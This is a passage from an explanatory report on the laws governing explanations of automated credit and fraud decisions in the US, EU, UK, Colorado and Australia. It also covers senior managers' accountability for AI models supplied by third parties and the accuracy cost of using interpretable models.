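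The main conclusion of the 2022 circular still holds, because Regulation B requires accurate reasons and makes no exception for complex models. The examples are less secure, because a lender could now argue that "purchasing history" is specific enough, and the CFPB is less likely to challenge it. But state attorneys general, other federal regulators and applicants can also enforce the Act. The NCLC (2025), a consumer-law centre, has published advice on how lawyers can still use the withdrawn documents in court.

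### Colorado's additional duties

Colorado replaced its broad AI law in May 2026 with a narrower one, SB 26-189. The new law applies to decisions made from 1 January 2027, unless a legal challenge by the AI company xAI delays it, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *Colorado AI Act Repealed and Replaced by Narrower Statute Focused on Transparency* (2026). Under the statute, the Colorado General Assembly's *Concerning the Use of Automated Decision-Making Technology in Consequential Decisions*, adverse outcomes include decisions that deny, end or materially restrict a consumer's access to a service. The duty to explain an adverse outcome applies if automated technology "materially influenced" the decision, so a lender cannot avoid it by having an employee make the final choice.

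A summary on Mondaq describes three duties. The firm must tell consumers about the technology before using it, send a notice within 30 days of an adverse outcome, and let people see and correct their data and request human review. It must provide that review only as far as is commercially reasonable. The law firm ArentFox Schiff's *Colorado Replaces Its Landmark AI Act With New Framework* adds that consumers can ask for the system's name, version number and developer, and for the types and sources of personal data it used. Crosman (2026), in *What Colorado's amended AI law means for banks*, describes a wider duty to show customers all the data that AI used to refuse a loan or account. The difference matters when a credit file contains a mistake, because a customer who learns only that the bank used "payment history" cannot tell whether their file includes someone else's missed payment. A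 bank should therefore be ready to show the data itself.

State officials have since adopted detailed rules. PYMNTS's *Colorado’s AI Rules Reach Loan Servicing and Debt Collection* (2026) reports that the rules cover automated decisions about existing loans and specify when a firm can decline a request for human review. Only the state attorney general can enforce the law, and penalties can reach $20,000 per violation. Until 2030, firms get 60 days to correct a violation before enforcement.

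### Meaningful information under EU data protection law

The EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) restricts decisions that software makes without human involvement if they have legal or similarly significant effects. Article 22 allows them only if they are necessary for a contract, if a law authorises them, or if the person explicitly consents. If the firm relies on a contract or consent, the person can demand human intervention and contest the result. Article 15 lets the person ask for "meaningful information about the logic involved". A single declined card payment probably has too small an effect for these rules to apply, but freezing an account that receives someone's wages probably qualifies. The European Commission proposed new wording for Article 22 in November 2025, so firms should check the current text.

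Lawyers disagreed for years about who owed this information and how detailed it had to be. The Court of Justice of the European Union settled much of the disagreement in two cases about credit scores.

The first, SCHUFA (C-634/21), concerned Germany's best-known credit agency. A lender refused someone a loan after receiving negative information from SCHUFA, and the applicant asked the agency about the data behind their credit score. SCHUFA disclosed the score and outlined its method, but treated the inputs and their weights as trade secrets. It also argued that the lender had made the decision and that it had only supplied a score.

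In December 2023 the Court ruled that calculating the score was itself an automated decision if the lender "draws strongly" on it. According to the German court that referred the case, lenders refused almost all consumer loan applications with a low score. Under SCHUFA's argument, nobody would have owed the applicant an explanation of the score, because the lender could not explain it and the agency would have had no duty to. The ruling concerned a score passed from one company to another, but the same reasoning makes it risky for a bank to rely on an underwriter's signature as evidence that a person made the decision if its underwriters nearly always follow the bank's own score.

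In the second case, Dun & Bradstreet Austria (C-203/22), a mobile phone company refused a customer a contract costing about €10 a month because an automated check by the credit agency Dun & Bradstreet had found the customer not creditworthy. An Austrian court held that the agency had not given the customer meaningful information about the logic behind the check. When the customer tried to enforce that ruling, the Vienna court handling the dispute asked the Court of Justice what the agency had to disclose.

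The Court answered in February 2025 that the agency must explain the procedure and principles it actually applied to the customer's data to reach the result. The explanation must be concise and easy to understand, so handing over a complicated formula or describing every step of the calculation is not enough. The Court suggested that it might be enough to tell the customer how much the result would have changed with different personal data. This is close to a counterfactual explanation, which states what would have had to be different for the outcome to change.

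The earlier applicant's estimated risk of default, 31%, was above the lender's limit of 25%. A letter stating that the lender "uses statistical methods to assess risk" would explain too little, and the applicant could not make sense of a printout of 500 decision trees. The lender could instead list the data it used and tell the applicant that the estimate would have been 22% if their card balances had been below half their credit limits. This would probably meet the Court's standard, provided the model does produce 22% when the lender reruns it with the lower balances. A US-style reason such as "high use of existing credit" might not, because it does not show how much the balances affected the estimate.

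EU borrowers also have a newer right that applies even if an underwriter makes the final decision. Under Article 18 of the revised Consumer Credit Directive, which member states had to apply from 20 November 2026, a consumer can request a clear explanation of any credit assessment that involves automated processing of personal data. The consumer can also ask for a review of the assessment and the decision. The directive generally covers loans of up to €100,000, which includes most personal loans.

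### High-risk systems under the AI Act

Most duties in the EU's AI Act apply to "high-risk" systems. Annex III lists two main uses in finance: assessing the creditworthiness of individuals, and assessing risk and setting prices for individuals in life and health insurance. It explicitly excludes AI that detects financial fraud. Loans to companies, motor insurance and trading are not on the list either, so a bank can have a high-risk credit model and a fraud model that the Act barely regulates.

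Article 13 requires the provider, which develops the system, to design it so that the deployer, which uses it, can interpret the output. The provider must also supply instructions that cover the system's accuracy, its limits and any features that help explain its results. A bank that buys a credit model can therefore demand these instructions from the provider, and a bank that builds its own takes on the provider's duties.

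Article 86 of the AI Act gives people a right to an explanation of a decision based on a high-risk system's output if the decision has legal or similarly significant effects and they consider that it has harmed their health, safety or fundamental rights. The deployer must clearly explain the system's role and the main elements of the decision. Unlike Article 22 of the GDPR, this applies even if a person made the decision on the basis of the system's output. An underwriter who relied on a 31% risk estimate would have to explain how much weight it carried and what else counted. The right applies only where EU law does not already provide it, so it may add little to the GDPR and the Consumer Credit Directive for ordinary loans. It could matter more for life and health insurance, which the directive does not cover.

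These duties were due to apply from August 2026, but the EU postponed them through its Digital Omnibus on AI, an amending regulation that entered into force on 27 July, as Cooley notes. The rules for Annex III systems will now apply from 2 December 2027, according to Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published* and the Slovenian regulator AKOS. Orrick's *EU AI Act Update* (2026) lists the delay first among eight changes for firms to prioritise.

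Article 86 will probably apply from December 2027, because the right it grants depends on a system being high-risk, and the EU has also postponed the rules that define this. The date is less clear because Article 86 is in a separate chapter from the main requirements for high-risk systems, so a lawyer could argue that the delay does not cover it. Systems already in use by December 2027 get a grace period under Article 111, which generally lasts until their design changes significantly. Neither delay is a reason for a lender to put off preparing explanations, because the GDPR and the Consumer Credit Directive already require them.

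### What UK firms must tell customers and regulators

The UK kept the GDPR after leaving the EU but has since relaxed its rules on automated decisions. The Data (Use and Access) Act 2025 replaced Article 22 with Articles 22A to 22D, which took effect in February 2026. Firms can now make significant decisions without human involvement on most of the usual legal grounds for using data. They still face strict limits on using sensitive data such as health records. Article 22C requires firms to give people information about these decisions and let them comment, obtain human intervention and contest the result.

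A decision counts as fully automated if no person had "meaningful" involvement in it. An underwriter who approves every recommendation without reading it would probably not count as meaningfully involved. UK customers can still request information about the logic of an automated decision under Article 15. UK courts do not have to follow the two Court of Justice rulings, which came after Brexit, but can take them into account.

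The Consumer Duty, a set of FCA rules, requires firms that serve retail customers to act to deliver good outcomes and to communicate in a way that helps customers make informed decisions. A firm must monitor the outcomes its customers receive and check whether any group does worse than others. Its board must review the evidence at least once a year, and the FCA can ask to see it. A lender could meet its notice duties for every refusal and still breach the Consumer Duty if its records showed that customers with irregular incomes kept getting worse outcomes and it had neither investigated nor acted.

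The FCA has no separate rule on explaining AI. Latham & Watkins' *The AI Revolution* (2026) shows how the FCA applies its existing rules instead. The FCA links transparency to the Consumer Duty and to Principle 7, which covers clear communication with clients, and it links the right to contest a decision to its complaints rules. Mills found this framework sound and reported that firms wanted help interpreting it rather than changes to it. In January 2026, however, the House of Commons Treasury Committee concluded that regulators had left firms with little practical clarity, and it asked the FCA for detailed guidance by the end of the year. The FCA disputed the criticism but agreed to provide more guidance, and it planned to publish examples of good and poor practice later in 2026.

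### What a firm can or must withhold

Firms often cite trade secrets when they refuse to explain a model. In the Dun & Bradstreet case, the Court of Justice rejected an Austrian rule that generally denied people access to information that would reveal a business secret. A firm that wants to protect a secret must give the disputed information to the data protection authority or the court, which weighs the firm's interests against the customer's and decides how much the customer can see. A bank that rents a model therefore needs a contract that lets it show the supplier's confidential documents to an authority. The conflict is often smaller than firms suggest. If a model has 300 inputs, telling an applicant that lower card balances would have changed the result reveals little about the other 299.

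Firms have a stronger case for withholding details of fraud controls, but fraudsters can learn a good deal from refusals alone. Suppose a bank declines online payments above a fixed limit, somewhere between £1 and £1,024. A fraudster can find the limit to the nearest pound in ten attempts by halving the range each time. If the model also considers the shop, the time and the device, the fraudster first has to find out which of them matters, so secrecy protects a model with many inputs better than a single fixed rule. A message such as "device not recognised" weakens that protection by revealing which input mattered.

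UK law limits what firms must disclose about their fraud systems but does not exempt those systems altogether. When a bank blocks a card, it must give the customer its reasons beforehand or immediately afterwards, unless doing so would compromise reasonable security measures or be unlawful. The Data Protection Act 2018 also lets firms withhold information from an access request, but only as far as disclosing it would be likely to hinder the prevention or detection of crime. A bank could use this exemption to keep its fraud thresholds secret, but it would find it harder to justify refusing to confirm which payment it blocked.

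Sometimes a firm must stay silent. Suppose a bank's model flags a transfer as possible money laundering, and an employee reports it to the authorities. Under the UK's Proceeds of Crime Act 2002, telling the customer about the report is a crime, known as tipping off, if it is likely to prejudice an investigation. The maximum sentence is two years in prison. The rules on refused payments do not require notice where giving it would be unlawful.

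If a bank explains every delay except those involving suspicion, its silence will alert the suspects. It needs a neutral message, such as "we are carrying out checks", that it also uses for many innocent delays. The message must be true, since the bank also has a duty not to mislead customers. US law also forbids a bank to reveal that it has filed a suspicious activity report, but the ban does not generally cover the underlying facts. A lender that refuses a loan because it could not verify the applicant's income can still give that reason, as long as it does not mention the report.

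### Does the law demand full explanation in real time?

None of the duties in the table requires a full account of how a system reached its output. US applicants are entitled to the principal reasons, but not to an explanation of how each factor affected the decision. The Court of Justice requires an explanation that an ordinary person can follow, which rules out a complete description of a complex model. The AI Act requires an explanation of the main elements of a decision.

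Few duties apply at the moment of decision, and those that do require little. A firm can write its notices about automated decision-making months before a customer applies. The EU's Consumer Credit Directive requires lenders to report a refusal without delay, but to explain it only if the consumer asks. Payment law comes closest to requiring reasons in real time, but a bank that refuses a payment has until the end of the next business day at the latest to notify the customer, and it must give reasons only "if possible". The deadline is tighter when a bank blocks a card, but the bank can still give its reasons immediately afterwards if it could not do so before.

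The later deadlines still affect what a firm has to do beforehand. Most of these explanations must describe what the system actually did, so the firm has to choose a model whose reasons it can identify and keep an audit trail from the time of the decision. A US lender that discovers only on day 29 that it cannot identify the reasons has one day left to send the notice. It could delay giving reasons by telling the applicant about the right to ask for them, but if the applicant asks, the lender will have 30 days to provide reasons that it may not be able to get from its model.

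## Deciding who answers for the outcome

A lender must answer for refusing an applicant even if it cannot work out why its model produced that decision and nobody at the lender chose it. Data scientists trained the model, a committee approved it and a manager set the risk limit. Software then applied that limit to an applicant none of them knew about. Mills cites statements by the Law Commission, which advises on law reform in England and Wales, that AI systems have no legal personality, so nobody can sue or prosecute the model instead.

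Responsibility falls first on the firm. If the refusal broke the rules, the firm may have to compensate the applicant and the FCA can fine it, even if no single employee was at fault. Deciding whether an individual should answer too is harder. Shareholders ultimately bear a company's fines, and a company may run a risky system if it expects to earn more from it than it would pay in fines. Mills argues that in a race to adopt AI, personal liability could stop firms from treating penalties as a cost of doing business. FCA rules forbid a firm to pay an employee's FCA fine, so managers cannot easily pass that cost back to the firm.

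### How the Senior Managers Regime works

The UK introduced the Senior Managers Regime for banks in 2016 and later extended it to insurers and most other financial firms. A parliamentary commission had found that top bankers avoided blame for failures by claiming ignorance or hiding behind collective decisions. Parliament therefore designed the regime to cover outcomes that no senior person had chosen, long before banks used language models.

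A regulator must approve each person who takes on a senior management function, such as chief executive or chief risk officer. The regulator is the FCA or, for banks and insurers, often the Prudential Regulation Authority (PRA), the part of the Bank of England that supervises their financial soundness. The firm also submits a statement of responsibilities, which sets out what the person is in charge of. The manager must take reasonable steps to prevent the firm from breaking the rules in that area.

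To penalise a manager under this duty, the regulator must prove that the firm broke a rule, that the breach happened in the manager's area, and that the manager did not take the steps reasonably expected of someone in that position. One mistaken refusal is therefore not enough. Parliament originally planned to make managers prove they had acted reasonably, but dropped the plan before it took effect. FCA guidance compares the manager with a competent person in the same role at the time, so missing a step that seems obvious only in hindsight does not count against the manager.

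Senior managers can also be liable under the regulators' conduct rules, according to the law firm Addleshaw Goddard. These rules require them to take reasonable steps to control their part of the business effectively and to make sure it complies with regulation. Where the Consumer Duty applies, managers must also act to deliver good outcomes for retail customers. The FCA looks for personal culpability, meaning that the manager acted deliberately or fell below a reasonable standard. It can fine managers who break these rules or ban them from the industry.

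No senior management function is dedicated to AI. The law firm Foot Anstey's *What FCA wants to see from advisers using AI* notes that the FCA has consulted on creating a specific responsibility for AI, adding AI to managers' existing statements, or issuing guidance about reasonable steps instead. The regulators have since told Parliament that they see no need for a dedicated function. Addleshaw Goddard, another law firm, expects attention to fall on the chief operations function, which usually covers technology, and the chief risk function. But it doubts that the head of lending could escape responsibility for an AI lending system by pointing to those two colleagues.

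All three could be liable for different failures. The operations chief might have bought a model without securing notice of updates, the risk chief might have approved a weak test, and the head of lending might have ignored the results. Many smaller lenders have no approved chief of operations or risk, so the work falls to the chief executive or another director. Whatever its size, a firm should write down who decides whether a new version goes live and who can switch the model off, because otherwise each manager can reasonably believe that somebody else is monitoring it.

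### A supplier's update that raises refusals

Suppose a lender rents its credit model from a supplier and receives 10,000 applications a month, 1,000 of them from self-employed people. It refuses 30% of the self-employed applicants and 20% of the others. At the start of March the supplier updates the model, and the refusal rate for self-employed applicants rises to 42%, while the rate for everyone else stays the same. The head of lending, who is the responsible senior manager, receives a monthly report of the overall refusal rate, which rises from 21% to 22.2%. A change in the mix of applicants could easily cause such a small rise, so nobody investigates. By the end of August the lender has refused about 720 more people than it would have under the old version.

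The FCA would first have to show that the lender broke a rule. A higher refusal rate does not prove this, because the new version may be better at identifying people who cannot repay. The lender can check by running it on the applications of self-employed people who borrowed two years ago. Suppose the new version would have refused 120 of them. If 40 of the 120 defaulted (33%), the new version correctly put them above the lender's 25% limit. If 10 defaulted (8%), it was wrong, and the lender has been turning away good customers. UK discrimination law does not protect self-employed people as a group, but a lender that never checked how they were faring would probably have breached the Consumer Duty.

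If the FCA proves a breach, the head of lending needs evidence of what they did at each point where they could have prevented or noticed the problem, but does not have to explain the model's arithmetic. For the period before the update, the evidence should include a contract that requires the supplier to give notice of updates, the results of a test on past applications broken down by type of applicant, and a record of who approved the new version and why. Such a test would have shown the extra refusals before they affected any real applicants.

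The supplier may have changed the model without telling anyone. The manager could then point to the contract's notice clause, but the FCA could reply that a competent manager would not have relied on it alone. A monthly report of refusal rates by type of applicant would have shown the change anyway. With 1,000 applicants, chance typically moves the refusal rate by about 1.5 percentage points, so a rise of 12 points would have been obvious in the first month.

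The duty also covers letting a breach continue. If the manager tested the update carefully, but received an April report showing the 42% and did nothing until September, they might escape liability for March and still be liable for the following months. A reasonable manager might have gone back to the old version, sent self-employed applicants to underwriters, and reconsidered the people the lender had already refused. If the supplier had deleted the old version and the lender had no other way to score applications, the manager would have to explain why they had accepted an arrangement with no fallback.

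### Models the firm cannot inspect

The head of lending cannot defend the extra refusals by blaming the supplier. WilmerHale's *AI and the UK Financial Conduct Authority* (2026) summarises the FCA's view that firms remain accountable for complex models and third-party models, and that a lack of explainability does not excuse a breach. According to the law firm, discriminatory outcomes can also breach the FCA's principles or the Consumer Duty, even if nobody intended them. The lender may be able to recover money from the supplier under their contract, but it cannot pass on the duties it owes to the regulator and the customer.

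This rule puts responsibility on the company that chose to use the model and can stop using it. If firms could transfer responsibility by contract, they would have a reason to buy the models they understood least. But the rule is hard to follow. In April 2026 the FCA published what it had learned from around 140 firms during 2025. MLex's *UK FCA flags challenges overseeing AI use by third-party suppliers in finance* (2026) reports that these firms found it hard to assess whether suppliers' use of AI fitted their own risk frameworks. Addleshaw Goddard adds that detailed checks on a proprietary "black box" tool, or expert advice about it, may not be realistic.

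A firm can test what such a model does without seeing inside it. The lender in the example needed only its own past applications and the right to run the new version on them. Such tests are good at finding common errors but often miss rare ones. If a firm runs 1,000 cases and finds no serious failure, the true failure rate could still be as high as 0.3%, or 30 failures a month among 10,000 customers. A manager who relies on these tests therefore also needs a way to catch and correct the failures they miss.

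An older case shows that a supplier's assurances may be a weak defence. In 2018 the UK bank TSB moved its customers to a new IT platform run by a sister company, and many of them lost access to their accounts. In 2023 the PRA fined the bank's former chief information officer £81,620 for failing to take reasonable steps to ensure that TSB managed and supervised the outsourcing properly. Among other failings, the bank had not obtained enough assurance that the supplier was ready. The case did not involve AI, but most firms in the Bank of England's 2026 survey similarly relied on suppliers' assurances.

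Regulators can also supervise a few suppliers directly. Under the critical third parties regime, the Treasury can designate a company if its failure could threaten the stability of the financial system or confidence in it. Regulators then oversee the services that the company provides to the industry. The Treasury Committee wants major AI and cloud providers to be designated. This would help with outages that hit many banks at once, but would do little about the extra refusals in the example because the regime, as Mills notes, complements rather than replaces firms' own responsibilities.

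### Where greater autonomy strains the regime

Mills assessed how well the Senior Managers Regime works at each autonomy level, from the operator, who uses AI as a tool, to the observer, who only monitors it. The review concluded that the regime works well at levels 1 to 3, although at level 3 somebody may need to challenge the system's recommendations. At level 4, where a person approves what the system has prepared, accountability remains clear but oversight becomes harder. Level 5 is the "pressure point", where a named manager is still accountable but will probably struggle to produce evidence of meaningful human control.

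The review attributes this partly to opacity and to drift, a change over time in a model's inputs or its performance on them. It also points to chains of systems that span a firm and its suppliers, where a manager may struggle to show that they took reasonable steps. The firm remains accountable for the whole chain even though it does not control every part. Mills fears that the regulator may be unable to identify who was actually responsible for the outcomes of AI decisions.

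Most of these causes can also arise when a system has little autonomy. The lender in the example used an ordinary scoring model, but it was opaque, came from a supplier and changed without the manager noticing.

High autonomy makes an AI system harder to test in advance. A manager can test a scoring model on 10,000 past applications and expect the next 10,000 to look similar. But an agent may respond to an unusual complaint with a sequence of actions that no test covered, so the manager has to rely more on limits, such as a maximum refund, and on the ability to stop the agent. The problem is still small because few firms give agents broad autonomy yet.

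It is also unclear whether the lack of evidence would help or hurt the manager. The regulator has to prove that the manager failed to take reasonable steps, so the manager might escape liability because nobody can establish what would have prevented the harm. But the regulator could also count the missing evidence against the manager, by arguing that a competent manager would not have deployed a system without a way to show that it was under control.

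Mills names two developments that could ease the pressure. New kinds of model may be less opaque and less random than today's. Better assurance tools, which test systems before and during use, could help managers take reasonable steps, including against risks from suppliers' models. Managers cannot rely on the new models, since nobody knows when they will be ready for lending or claims. The assurance tools are already partly available, but they may also raise the standard for what counts as reasonable. Once most lenders test every update on past applications, a manager who does not will find it hard to argue that they took reasonable steps.

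### Whether managers know what is expected of them

The FCA has ruled out new regulations for AI, and most of those who responded to Mills also preferred to keep the existing framework. No firm argued for changing the Senior Managers Regime's model of accountability, but respondents thought clearer guidance on reasonable steps would make firms more confident about adopting autonomous systems. The case for this approach is that a duty to act reasonably can adapt to new technology, while a detailed rule about today's models might be out of date within a year.

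HCR Law's *FCA’s AI regulation of industry impacts* (2026) reports that some in the industry consider it unduly burdensome to hold managers accountable for AI systems they do not fully understand. The FCA replies that it is reasonable to expect some understanding from a senior manager. A hospital director does not need to know how to perform surgery, but should know the hospital's death rates and what happens when they rise. Similarly, the head of lending should know who the lender is refusing, even without understanding neural networks.

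The Treasury Committee wanted the regulators to go further. In its January report, *Artificial intelligence in financial services* (2026), it requested guidance that partly concerned senior managers. Regulation Tomorrow's *House of Commons Treasury Committee report on AI in financial services* describes this part as covering managers' accountability for harm caused through AI and the level of assurance regulators expect from them. Insurance Journal's *Britain Needs ‘AI Stress Tests’ for Financial Services, Lawmakers Say* (2026) adds that the guidance was to explain how much managers need to understand the systems they oversee. The Committee had heard evidence that some managers struggled to assess the risks of opaque tools. According to Addleshaw Goddard, it also appears to have heard that fear of personal liability was holding back adoption.

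The two sides disagree about how precisely regulators should define reasonable steps, but neither wants to abolish the regime. The FCA published its promised examples of good and poor practice on 19 October 2026. The FCA's *AI in financial services* (2026) draws on the regulator's supervision of firms, discussions with the industry and AI Lab, where firms can try out systems with its support. LawFuel's *FCA Issues Guidance for Firms on Their Use of AI* (2026), which carries an analysis by Latham & Watkins, lists three areas of focus: the Consumer Duty and vulnerable customers, governance and accountability, and operational resilience (a firm's ability to keep services running through disruption).

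Press reports emphasised the weaknesses. *Data Quality for AI Governance* (Wraight, 2026) says the FCA found that governance was lagging behind the spread of AI, and lists weak oversight, unclear accountability and gaps in monitoring. *FCA guidance warns about 'overreliance' on AI providers* (O'Hanlon, 2026) highlights the danger of depending too heavily on suppliers. Law360's *FCA Poised To Crack Down On Industry-Wide AI Failings* reports lawyers' warnings that the regulator will act on failings it detected at more than 200 firms. The law firm Latham & Watkins expects closer supervision and advises firms to compare each of their AI uses with the examples.

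David Rundle, a partner at the law firm BCLP, was less impressed, arguing in Investment Week's *BCLP lawyer David Rundle* (2026), an opinion piece of 18 November, that the findings shed little light on what regulators expect and that AI exposes a gap in the accountability of senior managers. Six days later the FCA published its expectations for AI agents in *Our approach to Agentic AI* (2026), which also addresses technology providers and social media platforms. Professional Adviser's *FCA warning on agentic AI* (2026) reports the FCA's reminder that regulatory obligations remain with the business and its senior managers. This does not address Rundle's complaint, because managers already know that they are accountable and want to know how much they must do.

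An example from the law firm Addleshaw Goddard shows why it is hard to decide who answers for the outcome. A senior manager approves an AI tool that did well in a pilot, after experts warn that it will sometimes behave unexpectedly and that nobody can fully prevent this. The average time to reach an outcome falls from a month to two days. In 95% of cases the customer gets the same outcome sooner, but in the other 5% the tool fails badly and causes serious harm. The firm sees strong arguments that the manager is not personally culpable, but considers the matter arguable under the current rules.

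The strength of the manager's defence depends on more than the percentages. If the tool handles 10,000 claims a year, it seriously harms 500 customers so that 9,500 can have an answer four weeks earlier. The defence would be strong if the pilot had shown far fewer failures, and the firm noticed the first few within days and then stopped the tool. It would be weak if the pilot had already shown a 5% failure rate, or if the failures were concentrated in a group whose claims the firm could have sent to a person, such as customers with complex medical claims. The FCA could give managers much of the clarity they want by publishing worked cases of this kind with its verdict on each. It could not set a single acceptable failure rate, because a failed claim for cancer treatment causes more harm than one for a lost suitcase.

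### Does AI create a responsibility gap?

Philosophers have argued since at least 2004 that learning machines can leave nobody responsible for the harm they do. People usually blame someone for an outcome only if that person could have foreseen and controlled it. The developers of a learning system may be unable to predict what it will do, and its users may be unable to control it. If the system then causes harm, blaming either group seems unfair, and blaming the machine seems pointless.

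*Four Responsibility Gaps with Artificial Intelligence* (Santoni de Sio and Mecacci, 2021) divides this problem into four gaps. A culpability gap exists when nobody deserves blame for the harm. A moral accountability gap exists when the people involved can no longer understand and explain to others what they and their systems did. A public accountability gap exists when citizens cannot get an explanation from officials. An active responsibility gap exists when the people who build and use a system lack the awareness, ability or motivation to prevent future harm. Mills cites the paper to support the concern about high autonomy.

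The Senior Managers Regime avoids much of the culpability problem because it holds the manager responsible for oversight rather than for the individual refusal. The head of lending could have foreseen that an update might change who gets a loan, and had the power to order a test, even though they could not have foreseen that the model would refuse a particular self-employed plumber in April. Because they had this knowledge and control, it is fair to blame them if they neglected their oversight. Under the same regime, a sales director who never trains or checks a human sales team can be liable for its mis-selling without having met any of the customers.

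When a manager takes every reasonable step and the system still causes harm, the firm may have to compensate the customers, but no individual deserves blame. If such cases are rare, it is persuasive to call them accidents, like the breakdown of a well-maintained lift. If a system often causes serious harm that nobody can prevent, the manager who approved it can be asked whether it was reasonable to put it in charge of claims or loans at all. The difficult cases fall between these two, such as the tool that fails 5% of the time.

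The regime also helps with active responsibility, because a manager whose name appears next to a system on an official document has a strong motive to learn about it. It does much less for moral accountability. The FCA could fine the head of lending, and the plumber would still not know why the model refused the loan. Liability may encourage a firm to find out, but punishing a manager will not produce an explanation if the firm has no records or cannot interpret the model.

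Liability can also fall on the wrong person. The anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish (2019), in *Moral Crumple Zones*, compares some human operators to the part of a car that crumples to protect the driver, because they absorb the blame for a failure and protect the technology and the company behind it. An employee who must approve 300 AI-drafted decisions a day, without time to read them, is in this position. The UK regime reduces the danger by placing its heaviest duties on senior people, who can hire more staff or withdraw the system. But the head of a UK subsidiary may have to use a model that the parent company chose abroad. That manager needs real authority to refuse or suspend the model, and should object in writing if the parent does not grant it.

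Santoni de Sio and Mecacci propose designing systems and organisations so that people keep meaningful control. The system should respond to the reasons that matter to the people it affects, and at least one person should understand what it can do and their own responsibility for it. For the lender, this would mean a model that responds to applicants' ability to repay rather than how they earn their living, and a head of lending who knows that updates can change this. Naming the head of lending in a statement of responsibilities does not ensure that they understand the model or their responsibility for it.

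### A similar duty with different penalties in Australia

Australia's Financial Accountability Regime has applied to banks since March 2024 and to insurers and pension funds since March 2025. Like the UK, Australia makes firms register senior people and record their responsibilities, and these people must take reasonable steps to prevent serious breaches of specified financial laws. The main difference is that UK regulators can fine a manager for failing to take reasonable steps, while Australian regulators generally cannot. They can still disqualify the manager and seek penalties against people who were knowingly involved in a firm's breach. The firm must also hold back at least 40% of a senior person's bonus for four years, unless the amount is below a set minimum, and reduce the bonus if the person fails in their duties.

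Delayed pay suits AI failures that take a long time to appear. If an Australian lender's model wrongly refuses self-employed applicants for two years before anyone notices, the lender will still be holding part of the responsible manager's bonus from when the problem began. When two managers share a responsibility, the Australian duties apply to them jointly, which makes it harder for a head of lending and a technology chief to blame each other for an update that neither tested.

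## Choosing a model and deciding how explainable it must be

When a head of lending approves a model, they also determine how well the lender can explain why it refused a loan. The lender can choose an interpretable model, or a more complex one with after-the-fact explanations and tighter controls. Switching models later is expensive because the lender has to build and test a second model while customers are complaining about the first.

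The usual argument for a complex model is that it predicts better. It often does, but how much better depends heavily on the simpler model it is compared with.

### Three readable designs

A lender calculates the points in a scorecard from data on past borrowers. It sorts the borrowers into bands for each fact about them, such as whether they used under 30%, 30–60% or over 60% of their card limits. It then fits a logistic regression, a formula that estimates how much each band multiplies the odds of repayment when the other facts stay the same. Taking logarithms turns the multiplication into addition, so each band can be given points that add up to a score. On a common scale, every 20 points double the odds. If 20 people with 600 points repay for each one who defaults, then 40 repay for each default at 620 points and 10 at 580. A band that quadruples the odds is therefore worth 40 points.

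Bands are crude because an applicant who uses 61% of their card limit loses points that someone at 59% keeps. The points for card use are also the same whether the applicant's income is steady or irregular. The lender can add bands for combinations of facts or build separate scorecards for different groups, but each addition makes the system harder to read.

A generalised additive model replaces the bands with one curve per input. The software fits each curve to past loans, and the score is a starting value plus the values read off the curves. An additive model could have produced the applicant's 31% estimated risk of default as follows. The score is the logarithm of the odds of default, and it starts at −2.0, which corresponds to a 12% risk. The card-use curve adds 0.8 because the applicant uses 85% of their limits, the curve for recent loan applications adds 0.4, and the other curves cancel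 out. The total of −0.8 corresponds to a 31% risk. An underwriter can read the card-use curve at 45% instead, where it adds only 0.33, and find that the risk would have been 22%, under the lender's limit of 25%.

Staff can also use the curves to find mistakes before launch. If a lender accepted only a few very strong applicants with five missed payments, its records may suggest that five missed payments are safer than three. The chart will show a dip, and staff can flatten it. But a model with 300 inputs has 300 charts, so an additive model stays readable only if its builders limit the number of inputs. *Managing explanations*, a paper from the Bank for International Settlements' Financial Stability Institute (Pérez-Cruz, Prenio and colleagues, 2025), cites research suggesting that people can understand only about seven rules at once.

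Constrained boosted trees prevent the same mistake automatically. The lender sets a rule in the training software that more missed payments must never lower the estimated risk. Whenever the software tests a question about missed payments, it calculates a value for each side and discards the question if the side with more missed payments comes out safer. If the two sides get 0.10 and 0.20, the software also sets a boundary at the midpoint, 0.15. Later questions cannot move values on the safer side above that boundary or values on the riskier side below it. Every tree therefore follows the rule, and so does the sum of the trees.

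The lender can then promise every applicant that an extra missed payment, with everything else unchanged, did not improve anyone's score. This helps the lender answer complaints, but nobody can follow the sum of 500 trees, so the lender still needs an after-the-fact method to find the reasons for a refusal. A missed payment also changes other inputs, raising the applicant's balance and lowering their credit agency score, so the lender has to constrain those as well.

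### What readability costs in accuracy

Researchers often compare credit models by their AUC ("area under the curve"), which is the probability that a model gives a randomly chosen defaulter a higher risk score than a randomly chosen borrower who repaid. Random guessing scores 0.5 and a perfect model scores 1.

Monotonicity constraints usually reduce the AUC of boosted trees only slightly. Koklev (2025), in *What's the Price of Monotonicity?*, trained constrained and unconstrained versions on five public credit datasets. On large datasets, the constraints typically reduced the AUC by less than 0.2%, often too little to distinguish from zero. The loss reached 2–3% on smaller datasets where the constraints covered many inputs. For a large lender whose model has an AUC of 0.780, a 0.2% loss would mean that the model wrongly ranks about two more in every thousand pairs of a defaulting and a non-defaulting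 borrower.

*Cost of Explainability in AI* (Dessain, Bentaleb and Vinas, 2023) used more than 50,000 real credit exposures to compare the returns from neural networks and boosted trees with those from logistic regression and additive models. The best opaque model earned 0.15 to 0.20 percentage points more a year than the best interpretable one, or £1.5–2 million a year on £1 billion of loans. Smoothing the additive model's curves to match expert judgement did not hurt its performance. *Challenging the Performance-Interpretability Trade-off* (Kruschel, Hambauer and colleagues, 2025) was a broader test that compared seven additive models with seven other common types on 20 datasets from various fields. It found no strict trade-off between accuracy and interpretability.

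The gap can be wider when the simple model is a logistic regression, the method behind most scorecards. *Understanding the Performance of Machine Learning Models to Predict Credit Default* (Alonso and Carbó, 2021) used data from a large Spanish bank and estimated that boosted trees would reduce the bank's required capital by 12.4–17% compared with a form of logistic regression. It also found that more complex models did not always predict better.

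These studies use different measures, so their results cannot be combined to rank the models. But they suggest that a lender that compares boosted trees only with its old scorecard will overstate how much accuracy it must give up for a readable model, because a good additive model may make up much of the difference. The lender should compare the models on its own data and test each one on loans made after the training period, because a flexible model can learn patterns that soon disappear and may then lose its advantage.

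### Rudin's case against explaining black boxes

The computer scientist Cynthia Rudin makes the best-known argument for interpretable models in *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions and Use Interpretable Models Instead* (2019). She points out that an explanation that matched a complex model in every case would be equivalent to the model, so the firm could use the explanation instead. Any simpler explanation must be wrong in some cases. If it misdescribes the model for one applicant in ten, a refused applicant can't tell whether their own explanation is accurate.

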